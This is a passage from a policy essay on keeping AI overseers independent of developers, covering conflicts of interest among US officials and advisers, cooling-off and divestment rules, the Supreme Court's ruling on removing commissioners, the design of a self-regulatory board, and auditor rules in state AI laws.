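In October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which advises him on AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC when it penalised KPMG. Hindustan Times lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

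According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Kupor helped build Andreessen Horowitz from its start in 2009 and was a managing partner there. The firm's founders are major donors to the super PAC Leading the Future. Michael was Uber's chief business officer until 2017. Clayton and Ferguson, by contrast, came from law and government. But Hindustan Times lists nobody from an AI safety group, a union or a consumer organisation. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump said the force would consult consumers and public-interest groups, but consulted groups have less influence than members who help draft the recommendations.

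MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes an interview in which Kupor said that the task force will not "sit around and wait for the companies" to vouch for their own work. He also discussed outside security audits that the government could verify. This is stricter than one would expect from someone who wanted only to please his former firm, but discussing audits does not commit the task force to anything.

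An official's past career is weak evidence of his present interests. For Kupor, the important question is whether he still has a share in the profits of Andreessen Horowitz's funds, since venture funds can take ten years or more to pay out. If he does, he could gain from a recommendation that raised the value of AI start-ups. If he has sold everything, the remaining concerns are the outlook he acquired at the firm and any hope of returning to it.

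### Ties on the safety side

People who want stricter rules also have employers, donors and investments. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its money and effort into preventing AI catastrophes, would make the institute less objective. The commerce secretary appointed him head of AI safety the next month.

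Christiano was well qualified, having led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions and founded the organisation from which METR grew. But he had also been a trustee of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. He left it to join the institute, which soon agreed to test models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A strict rule would also have kept him out of decisions on either company for a few years. Recusal cannot address the staff's complaint, though, because it was mainly about his beliefs. An agency can address that concern only by hiring people who disagree with one another.

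Dan Hendrycks had a more direct financial conflict. He runs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing. The bill would have required outside audits, so critics said he stood to profit from it. Only after critics had drawn attention to this direct financial interest did he end it, by giving up his stake in 2024. He challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. Hendrycks was an advocate, not an official, so legislators could reject his advice.

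The dispute over congressional fellows is about donors. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies, with money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Critics feared that the fellows would persuade legislators to focus on catastrophic risks and to support licences that suited the leading developers. Horizon says its funders do not choose the fellows or direct their work. Scientific societies have paid for similar fellowships since the 1970s, and congressional offices accept them because they cannot afford such experts. A fellow can still influence a bill by choosing which problems to raise with a legislator, so the office should publish who pays the fellow and which bills the fellow works on.

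Sacks made a broader accusation in November 2026, when he said on his podcast that Anthropic had been funding all of the safety groups for years (Freedom Bunker's *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026)). The accusation has some basis, because Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. But one large gift does not show that the company funds every group, and METR says it does not charge developers.

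Sacks had a more serious conflict of interest than Christiano or Hendrycks by the usual tests, because he had both official influence and hundreds of investments in the industry he advised on. Beliefs and friendships can still bias people who have no financial stake, and this is as true of someone who fears an AI catastrophe as of someone who has spent a career investing in start-ups.

### What a declaration of interests should contain

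Disclosure helps only if it is detailed enough for readers to judge possible conflicts of interest. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, examined what the United Nations' panel of 40 experts disclosed about itself. The panel's first report named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from technology wealth. But it did not give the amounts or conditions, or distinguish money from other support. It also contained no declarations of the members' interests.

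Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture. They want each member to publish a full declaration, and the panel to list every donor with the amount given and any conditions attached. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues prefer the public approach for the UN panel.

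A useful declaration for an AI overseer would list current and recent employers, shares and options, research grants, and job offers under discussion. It should give rough values, since a $5,000 holding and a $5 million holding call for different responses. It should also cover close relatives' jobs and shares. Some specialists would turn down a post that exposed their finances, but the overseer could publish values in broad bands to protect some of their privacy.

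Because a list of interests has no effect unless someone acts on it, Tucker and colleagues recommend a standing committee that can order a member to withdraw from a discussion. They also want author teams balanced between people with different interests, and donations pooled so that no government could link its money to a particular result. The article discloses that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, which lets readers weigh her criticism as the article recommends.

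### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period limits what officials may do after they leave. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* explains that American law mainly restricts former officials' attempts to influence their old colleagues, and does not generally stop them from joining a company they regulated. When the SEC's head of enforcement, Robert Khuzami, left for a large law firm, he could not appear before the SEC for a year, but POGO pointed out that he could still advise clients behind the scenes.

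Officials can also avoid the one-year ban for senior staff, because it applies only above a certain basic salary. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, studied the pay records of 22 million federal employees and found 35 agencies where unusually many people earned just under that amount. In those agencies, about 31% of regulators gave up pay to stay below the threshold, losing $11,000 on average. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. This is strong evidence that officials think about outside jobs while still in government.

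The same agencies issued fewer rules, and their rules cost companies less. Kalmenovitz and colleagues think this fits leniency better than strictness, but they note that agencies with many such employees differ from others in ways that could also explain the pattern. Lighter rules may also be better rules. An AI agency could at least prevent the avoidance by basing its ban on an official's duties instead of salary.

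According to a model in the study, abolishing the ban would increase recruitment by only 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. Drexel LeBow, a business school, gives somewhat different estimates in its account of the research, but the predicted effect on recruitment is still small: a tighter ban would reduce the supply of staff by 0.14%. These figures cover the whole federal government. AI specialists would have much more to lose, particularly if the ban stopped them from working for a developer at all.

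The table shows the cost for a hypothetical specialist who could earn $1 million a year at a developer and takes a government post at $250,000 for two years. During a ban, the specialist can earn $400,000 a year elsewhere.

| Rule after leaving | Income the specialist gives up | Extra cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | $1.5 million | Nothing |
| One-year ban on working for developers | $2.1 million | Nothing |
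| Two-year ban on working for developers | $2.7 million | Nothing |
| One-year ban, with the government making up lost income | $1.5 million | $600,000 |

If 50 specialists left each year, compensating them for lost income would cost $30 million. That might be worthwhile for the few officials who decide on releases, but less so for junior testers. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that a ban can discourage talented people from joining, and note that the hope of a private-sector job may also make officials work harder.

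### Divestment and recusal

Divestment removes a financial interest, but it can be expensive for people from AI companies. Shares in a private developer may be hard to sell, and employees who leave early may lose shares they have not yet earned. A sale can also bring a large tax bill. American law lets many officials postpone the tax if they reinvest in government bonds or broad funds, but it excludes temporary appointees such as Sacks. Congress could extend the tax relief to them, which would do less harm than losing good candidates and would leave fewer excuses for waivers.

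Recusal does little to deter recruits because officials can keep their shares in a company and stay out of decisions about it. It works poorly for people who make general policy. A rule on testing affects every frontier developer, so an adviser with shares in several of them would have to stay out of most of the work. Even a decision about one company can help its rivals. A former Anthropic employee who still owned shares in it might gain from a delay to an OpenAI model.

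Recusals can also leave a small agency short of staff. If an AI agency had 20 senior testers and eight had recently left the same developer, only 12 could examine that developer's next model. The agency could hire more widely, borrow testers from the British AI Security Institute or train its own graduates. These all take time, so the agency would need to plan its recusals before a developer asked for a quick decision.

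### Higher pay and career-long posts

Higher pay makes a later job with a developer less tempting, and it is the only one of these remedies that directly helps recruitment. Paying 100 testers $1 million a year each instead of $250,000 would cost an extra $75 million a year. That is a lot for a government laboratory, but little compared with the income of the companies it would examine. A $1 million salary would still not match the gains from shares in a successful developer, and higher pay would do nothing about shares the testers already owned or their loyalty to a former employer.

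Career-long posts would go further, because most staff would expect the agency to be their last employer. The patent study gives some support for this, since examiners who stayed did not favour firms near their old universities. But they may have stayed because they were less interested in those firms to begin with, so the result does not show that requiring people to stay would make them impartial.

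At the salaries in the table, a specialist who stayed for a whole career would also give up $15 million over 20 years. The agency would lose the strictness that deHaan and colleagues attribute to lawyers showing off their skill, and its staff's knowledge of how developers work could become outdated within a few years. It could instead keep a small permanent group to decide on releases, with high pay and good pensions, and hire testers from industry for shorter periods. The permanent staff would still depend on the testers for technical advice, so they would need enough expertise to notice when a tester was protecting a former employer.

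## Who appoints and removes the overseers

Impartial testers can do little if their agency's leaders owe their jobs to someone who wants a lenient decision. To prevent this, Congress for about a century made the heads of many regulatory agencies hard to dismiss. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and probably at most agencies like it, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The ruling has strengthened the case of writers such as Freedman and Gadinis, who want much of the checking of AI done outside a federal regulator.

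### How Congress made commissions independent

The FTC's design is typical. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. They serve staggered seven-year terms. The 1914 law that created the commission allowed the president to dismiss a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

A company that wants a favour from such a body has to win over three people instead of one. If it succeeds, the members from the other party have a reason to object in public. This safeguard and the staggered terms both depend on for-cause protection, because a president who can dismiss members at will can remove the other party's members and cut any term short.

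Suppose a commission has five seats, one term ends each year, and a new president has no allies among the members. If he can dismiss nobody without cause, he fills one seat in the first year, a second in the second year, and a third, which gives him a majority, in the third year. For a commission with an odd number of seats n,

years needed for a majority = (n + 1) ÷ 2,

so a commission with seven seats would take him until the fourth year. If he can dismiss members at will, he can remove all five on his first day, though the Senate still has to confirm their replacements.

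A new president often gains a majority on a real commission faster than this. The party limit usually leaves him with two members of his own party, so he needs only one more seat. He may get it in his first year if an opposing member's term ends or the outgoing chair resigns.

The delay protects the public from a short-lived bargain between a developer and a president. A developer that won a president's favour six months before a release could expect at most one new commissioner by the release date. But the delay would equally slow a president who had promised voters to clean up a commission that industry captured under his predecessor.

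### Trump v. Slaughter

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. He named a Republican to replace Lina Khan as chair, and she gave up her seat a few weeks later. In March he dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the district court. The Supreme Court suspended that court's order and took the case before the appeals court had decided it.

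Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 ruling. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary and won. The Court reasoned that FTC commissioners did not exercise the president's executive power, because the agency helped Congress by preparing reports and filling in the details of the law, and helped the courts judge cases.

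In 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that the officials he needs to help him carry out the laws are using his power. If he could not dismiss them, they could use it against his wishes, and voters could not fairly hold him responsible for the result. Roberts relied on the first Congress, which accepted in 1789 that the president could dismiss department heads, and on a 1926 ruling about a postmaster in Oregon. The FTC now writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies for penalties, all of which Roberts considered executive tasks.

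Roberts presented this as a benefit to voters. When officials use power badly, he wrote, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also doubted that protected commissioners had ever been free from politics, because an agency the president cannot control often becomes more obedient to Congress. Caruso (2026) makes a similar case for the ruling in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, describing the protected commissioners as officials "with no meaningful check on their power".

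Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that Humphrey had close connections with lumber companies in the north-west, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation before he joined the commission. The 1935 ruling that defended his tenure shows that for-cause protection can shield friends of industry as well as independent experts, though one case is not enough to establish that it usually helps industry.

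Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her dissent that Congress had good reason to keep some decisions at a distance from the president, who could otherwise use an agency to punish his enemies and reward his allies. She pointed to the FTC itself, where the dismissals had left only two Republicans and made the party limit and the seven-year terms useless. Slaughter warned after the ruling that presidents could replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", as NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* (2026) reported.

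Sotomayor also denied that commissioners had been beyond control. The president often names the chair and can influence an agency through its budget, and under the old rules he could dismiss a member who neglected the job. The FTC's priorities changed under Presidents Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden, although all four worked within for-cause protection. These points answer Caruso's claim that there was no meaningful check well, but they are weaker against Roberts, who wanted the president to be responsible for every decision, not only for the agency's general direction.

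### How far the ruling reaches

The majority left open a possible exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, because it may follow the tradition of two early national banks that presidents did not fully control. The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, the justices voted five to four to let her stay in office while her case continued, because he had not given her the notice and chance to respond that the law required. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow.

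An AI agency could hardly claim the same exception, since it would have no eighteenth-century predecessor. Placing it inside the Federal Reserve probably wouldn't help, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve, and in 2020 the Court still struck down its director's protection from being removed without cause.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the ruling likely covers other commissions that sue companies, make binding rules and decide cases. An AI regulator with the power to stop a release would almost certainly do at least one of these. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The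 majority did not decide whether presidents have that control, but if later courts read the opinion that way, a president could dismiss the scientists who test a model as well as the head of their agency.

Congress might try to restore party balance by requiring members of both parties to be present before a commission can act. A president who dismissed the other party's members could not then use the commission against anyone. But he could also use dismissals to stop the commission from acting, which is what a developer hoping for weak enforcement would want. The National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions, spent most of 2025 without enough members to decide cases after Trump dismissed one of its members.

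### What voters can correct

A president can end capture as well as cause it. Jimmy Carter helped end it at the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977 by making Alfred Kahn its chairman. The old rules didn't let him dismiss members at will, but he could appoint Kahn because a seat was vacant and the president named the chairman. With the power to dismiss members at will, he could have replaced the whole board as soon as he took office.

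Elections are a blunt way to control a regulator, however. Voters choose a president every four years, mostly on issues such as prices and wars, and few would change their vote because an agency had been lenient with one AI developer. They might never find out, since much of the evidence would be secret. A second-term president does not face voters again. The developer would know exactly what it had gained, and could donate to the president's party in return. Olson's argument about small groups therefore applies to a president as well as to a legislature.

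Gorsuch worried about what a president could do with many agencies at once. A business that survived one agency's investigation might then face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution that began with a third. A frontier developer may need export permission, merger approval and a defence contract in the same year, and the president could offer help with one in return for obedience on another. This is the government pressuring the company, the opposite of capture, but it would also lead an AI agency to depart from its published standards.

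Gorsuch also pointed out that Congress can give an agency power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both houses to take it back, because the president can veto the repeal. Congress therefore has a reason to give an AI agency narrow powers at first and add to them later.

### Why a private board needs a supervisor

Thomas's self-regulatory organization (SRO) would have some of the independence that federal commissions have lost, because the president could not dismiss its board. But a second constitutional rule limits such a board's power.

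Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not let private people govern others without government control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed the larger coal producers to set working hours and wages that bound the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which producers still proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

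Courts have since asked how complete the government's control must be. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a private horse-racing authority because the FTC could approve or reject the authority's rules but not rewrite them. Congress then let the FTC rewrite them. For the same reason, Thomas would let the supervisor of an AI SRO edit the SRO's rules.

The main recent case on FINRA is about its attempt to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, through a fast enforcement procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviewed it, and Alpine might have gone out of business in the meantime. In November 2024 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the decision, because Alpine was likely to win on the nondelegation argument. The court did not rule that FINRA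 as a whole was unconstitutional.

An AI SRO would face this problem whenever it wanted to stop a release quickly. If it ordered a 30-day delay and the supervisor needed 60 days to review the order, the delay would end before any government official had examined it. A court might accept this because a month's delay is less drastic than expulsion from the industry, or it might require the supervisor to confirm the order before it took effect. In that case, the supervisor would need experts ready to decide within days, and the SRO would lose some of the speed that its supporters value.

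The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms. Congress called it a private nonprofit corporation but had the SEC appoint its five members. The law let the SEC dismiss them only for cause, and SEC commissioners were thought to have the same protection from the president. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and rejected this double protection, so the SEC can now dismiss board members at will. It removed the board's chairman in June 2021, five months after a change of president, and the next chair left in July 2025 at the request of a new SEC chairman. After *Slaughter*, a president who wants to change the PCAOB can dismiss any SEC commissioners who oppose the change.

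A court can treat a board as part of the government even if it is called private. In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the national passenger railway, the Supreme Court treated a corporation as part of the government because Congress had created it by special law for public purposes and the government had kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. If federal officials chose most of the board of an AI self-regulatory organization, a court would probably apply the same reasoning, and the president could then demand the power to dismiss its members. Otherwise, the board would count as private, and its supervisor would need the final say over its decisions.

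Either way, the president could interfere through the supervisor, but a private board would make this slower and easier to see. He could have a strict rule rejected or rewritten, but he could not replace the people who proposed it, and they would be free to explain publicly what happened.

### How Thomas would choose the board

Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than industry governors. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The developers would elect the industry governors together, so no company would be guaranteed a seat. Each founding developer might have a seat at first, until membership passed a threshold set in the law. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a high threshold could make this temporary arrangement permanent.

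An independent majority is also meant to outvote any bloc of companies that own shares in one another. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, so governors from the two companies might vote together. FINRA counts people as independent if they have no material business relationship with a member firm. An AI board would have to decide whether this standard excludes a professor whose laboratory receives free computing credits from a developer.

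Governors would need to understand AI, but Thomas puts more weight on judgement and on experience of challenging powerful people. He thinks the best candidates would resemble activist investors more than eminent academics. Activist investors buy shares in a company and press its managers to change course. His priorities make sense because the technical staff would write the rules, while the board would approve them and hear disputes.

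To become an independent governor, a candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, so neither group could fill the board with its own allies. On a board like FINRA's, that would mean seven of the 12 independent votes and six of the 10 industry votes. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose the candidates, and the supervisor could veto them.

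But the rule also lets the companies refuse anyone they expect to be strict. If the independent governors served staggered five-year terms, two or three of their seats would open each year. If the industry governors blocked every candidate, they could outvote the independents ten to nine in the second year, after three vacancies. A supervisor who wanted to help the companies could do the same by vetoing every independent candidate. The law could prevent this by letting governors stay until their successors arrive, though some might then stay for many years.

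Thomas would let only the board remove a governor, but he does not specify the grounds or the number of votes. If a simple majority of the 22 governors were enough, the ten industry governors would need only two independents to dismiss a strict colleague. A two-thirds rule would require 15 votes, including at least five from independents. The law could also restrict the grounds to neglect and misconduct. *Slaughter* would not forbid such for-cause protection on a board that is truly private.

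Choosing the first independent governors is harder, because nobody would be in office to approve them. Thomas suggests that Congress either name them in the law or set up a selection committee with people from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. Developers would lobby over either method, and the choice of the first governors would matter for a long time because they would help choose their successors.

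In October 2002 a divided SEC chose William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, as the PCAOB's first chairman. News reports then revealed that Webster had led the audit committee of a company accused of fraud, and that the SEC's chairman had known this but had not told the other commissioners. Webster and the SEC's chairman both resigned within weeks. A committee selecting AI overseers could reduce the risk of a similar failure by publishing each candidate's interests and allowing time for objections before it votes.

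### To whom a self-selecting board answers

A board that chooses its own members has no obvious superior. The industry governors would answer to the developers who elect them. The independent governors would depend on their colleagues for reappointment, and the public could not vote out governors who approved a dangerous model. Roberts's argument about responsibility is strongest here, because voters could blame the president for his choice of supervisor, but he could reply that a private board had made the decision.

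Gadinis uses OpenAI's nonprofit board as a warning about relying on legal structure. The board had full legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and did so in November 2023. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. An SRO's board would be in a stronger position in one respect, because developers could not leave an organization with compulsory membership. But they could still ask Congress to change its powers, so it would also need support from outside the industry.

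### State, European and legislative appointments

Congress could also rely on overseers that neither the president nor the developers appoint. *Slaughter* interprets the federal Constitution, so it does not stop states from protecting their own officials from removal, and other countries have their own rules. The table gives the arrangements for four existing bodies.

| Body | Who appoints | Who can dismiss |
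|---|---|---|
| California's privacy agency (five-member board) | The governor chooses two members; the attorney general and the leaders of each legislative house choose one each | Whoever appointed the member |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The European Commission, under its staff rules |
| EU scientific panel on AI | The European Commission, for renewable two-year terms | The European Commission, which can also decline to renew a term |
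| US Government Accountability Office (its head) | The president, after a congressional commission recommends candidates, with the Senate's consent | Congress, for reasons listed in law or by impeachment |

Members of California's privacy agency have no for-cause protection against removal, but they answer to four different appointers. A company that won over the governor would still need one more appointer for a majority. A similar AI board could be hard for a president to influence, but the state's own companies could find it easier because many frontier developers have their headquarters in California, pay taxes there and could threaten to move. New York places its AI office inside a financial regulator whose head the governor chooses, so a company would only have to win over the governor. Capturing every state would be difficult, but a company might not need to if Congress overrode the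 state laws.

The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Most of its permanent staff are hard to dismiss, but they have to follow the commissioners' instructions. National governments that want to protect a local developer can put pressure on the commissioners, as France, Germany and Italy did over the act itself in 2023. A foreign government could also demand lenient enforcement in trade talks. The European Parliament can vote by a two-thirds majority to force the whole Commission to resign, but it is unlikely to use that power over one decision about an AI model.

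The scientific panel consists of up to 60 outside experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If they suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. The AI Office may then demand documents or examine the model, but it does not have to.

A developer would gain little by winning over one of the panel's 60 experts. The Commission is better placed to influence the panel, because it chooses the members and can decline to reappoint critics. Developers could also influence the experts' outlook through research grants and access to models, without employing any of them. Longer, non-renewable terms would give the experts less reason to please the Commission. If the panel could publish its alerts, the AI Office would find it harder to ignore one without explanation.

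A legislature can also appoint its own auditor. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending and programmes for Congress, serves a single 15-year term. That is longer than any president can serve, and the head cannot seek reappointment. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the GAO's head could not make binding decisions about budget cuts, because an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

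Within that limit, *Slaughter* leaves Congress some room. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore be able to protect the leaders of an AI testing office from removal if the office were inside Congress and only examined models and reported what it found. This would keep the facts further from politics than Freedman's plan, in which private testers would report to CAISI, inside the Commerce Department. But the office could not stop a release, and it would need Congress's subpoenas or the developers' consent to examine their models.

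The party that controls Congress could still capture such an office by cutting its budget. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's funding by almost half, although Congress did not adopt the cut. The Office of Technology Assessment, which explained scientific questions to legislators, lost all its funding in 1995 after the majority in Congress changed, even though its governing board had equal numbers from both parties.

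### Accountability without dismissal

If nobody outside a board can dismiss its members, the board needs other checks, and the simplest is a duty to publish its reasons. An overseer that allowed a model's release would have to state which tests the model passed, which results worried the testers and why the overseer accepted the remaining risk. Outside experts could then compare its decisions on different developers and ask why it had treated one more leniently. If the overseer kept some details secret, a second body with security clearance should check that it was not hiding a favour to a developer.

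Courts can enforce such a duty. American judges can overturn a federal agency's decision if the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain its reasoning. Thomas's plan would apply similar review to the supervisor of an AI SRO.

Judicial review works best against an overseer that does too much, since a developer that loses money from a decision has the right to sue and the money to do so. It is much weaker against corrosive capture, because American courts generally presume that an agency may choose not to enforce a rule, and members of the public often cannot show that the lack of enforcement has harmed them personally. Congress could correct some of this imbalance by setting deadlines for particular decisions, requiring the overseer to give reasons when it declines to act, and giving states or public-interest groups the right to sue. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed something close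 to the last of these.

Audits can examine conduct that never reaches a court. Since 2010 the law has required the GAO to report every three years on how well the SEC oversees FINRA. A similar audit for AI could take a random sample of the overseer's decisions, including those to take no action, and have other experts repeat some of the tests. If one in ten of the overseer's clearances were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one mistake. Because frontier developers release only a few major models a year, the auditors might have to examine every clearance.

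Budget approval is the strongest of these checks and the easiest to abuse. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget each year, and Thomas would give the supervisor of an AI SRO the same power. A supervisor could use it to question high salaries or insist on more inspections. But a president who could not dismiss the board could achieve much the same effect by having the supervisor refuse the money for its testers. The minimum rate for Thomas's levy would be of little use if the supervisor could stop the SRO from spending the money. The law could let last year's budget continue, adjusted for inflation, until the supervisor approved a new one and published its reasons for any cut.

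## What current AI laws and bills say about who checks the companies

Most of the protections that researchers recommend for auditors exist only in proposals. By December 2026, California, Illinois and New York had passed laws on frontier AI, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Members of Congress were considering several bills, and Anthropic had drafted one of its own. Under most of the laws and plans that call for an auditor, the developer may choose the auditor and is expected to pay for it.

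Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 tells a state agency to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 makes AI auditors register with the same agency from 2029. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027, makes developers report to a new state office but does not require an audit. Members of both parties introduced a bill called the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026.

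| Law or proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Conflicts barred | Who receives the findings | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company | Pay that depends on results; control by the company | Not specified | Courts, as evidence in a lawsuit |
| AB 1405 (California) | The company | Usually the company | Financial ties; checking one's own work; recent jobs at the company | The company | Not specified; the state can act against the auditor |
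| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer | The developer | A financial interest on either side; pay that depends on results | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions | The state attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required | A state office, which gets the developer's own reports | The state attorney general |
| White House Accord | Not specified | Not specified | The auditor must be "independent" | A committee of the company's board | The company |
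| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | Left to licensing rules | The Commerce Department and some state attorneys general, for incident reports | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Unclear, but evaluators must register | Unclear | Unclear | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours if a risk is imminent | The Commerce Department, through a federal judge |

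### Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law in July as the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit. The audit rule covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

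The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier safety. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make any payment depend on the audit's results.

These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest but leave the issuer-pays arrangement in place. A developer that dislikes a report must still pay for it but can hire a different auditor the next year, and the ban on result-based pay does not protect the first auditor from losing those future fees. Many of the factory auditors in Gujarat reported false results even under a three-year limit on auditing the same plant, which SB 315 lacks.

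The act does not define "financial interest". Donors fund several of the organisations best qualified to examine frontier models. Apollo Research, for instance, received early money from a grant-maker whose main donors include an early investor in Anthropic. A strict reading could bar such an evaluator from auditing Anthropic, while a loose one would allow the audit as long as the report mentioned the tie. The developer also initially judges whether an auditor is competent, because the act does not require any agency to approve the choice.

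The audit mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and published what the law requires. The act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the risks of using a model inside the company, but the developer sets the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. An auditor could therefore find full compliance with a lax framework, as under Google's plan. SB 315 goes further in one way by also requiring the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

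### California will have a register but requires no audits

AB 1405 sets stricter conditions for auditors than the Illinois law does. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check systems or controls they helped design, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Anyone who sells a covered audit without registering will break the law.

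The register does not have to open until January 2029, so the auditors Gadinis wrote about have probably not registered yet. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist. This only partly answers his question about what standard they should apply, because few appropriate standards exist for frontier models.

Legislators dropped one of the bill's more useful rules, which would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company they had audited for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply as soon as the work ends. The patent examiners in Tabakovic and Wollmann's study favoured firms that later hired them, and an auditor who hopes to work for a developer would face a similar temptation.

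Licensed accountants and their firms can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. Legislators had reason to allow this, since accounting firms already work under detailed rules on conflicts of interest and could otherwise face two sets. But the state accountancy board, rather than the agency that runs the register, would then investigate complaints against them.

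The register may also be expensive for small auditors. The agency expected the programme, under an earlier version of the bill, to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency set registration fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full earlier estimate, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but an evaluator with 15 staff might not be able to, and frontier AI already has too few evaluators.

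California does not make anyone hire these auditors. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment" rather than a duty to have an audit. California's register covers audits of compliance with state law, which appears to mean California law. If so, an auditor could examine a San Francisco developer under the Illinois act without appearing on the register.

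### How SB 813 lost its incentives

SB 813 comes closest to the plan for IVOs that Andrew Freedman defends. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names his organisation, Fathom, as the bill's source. That analysis described a January 2026 version, which would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law instead gives a smaller job to an existing agency.

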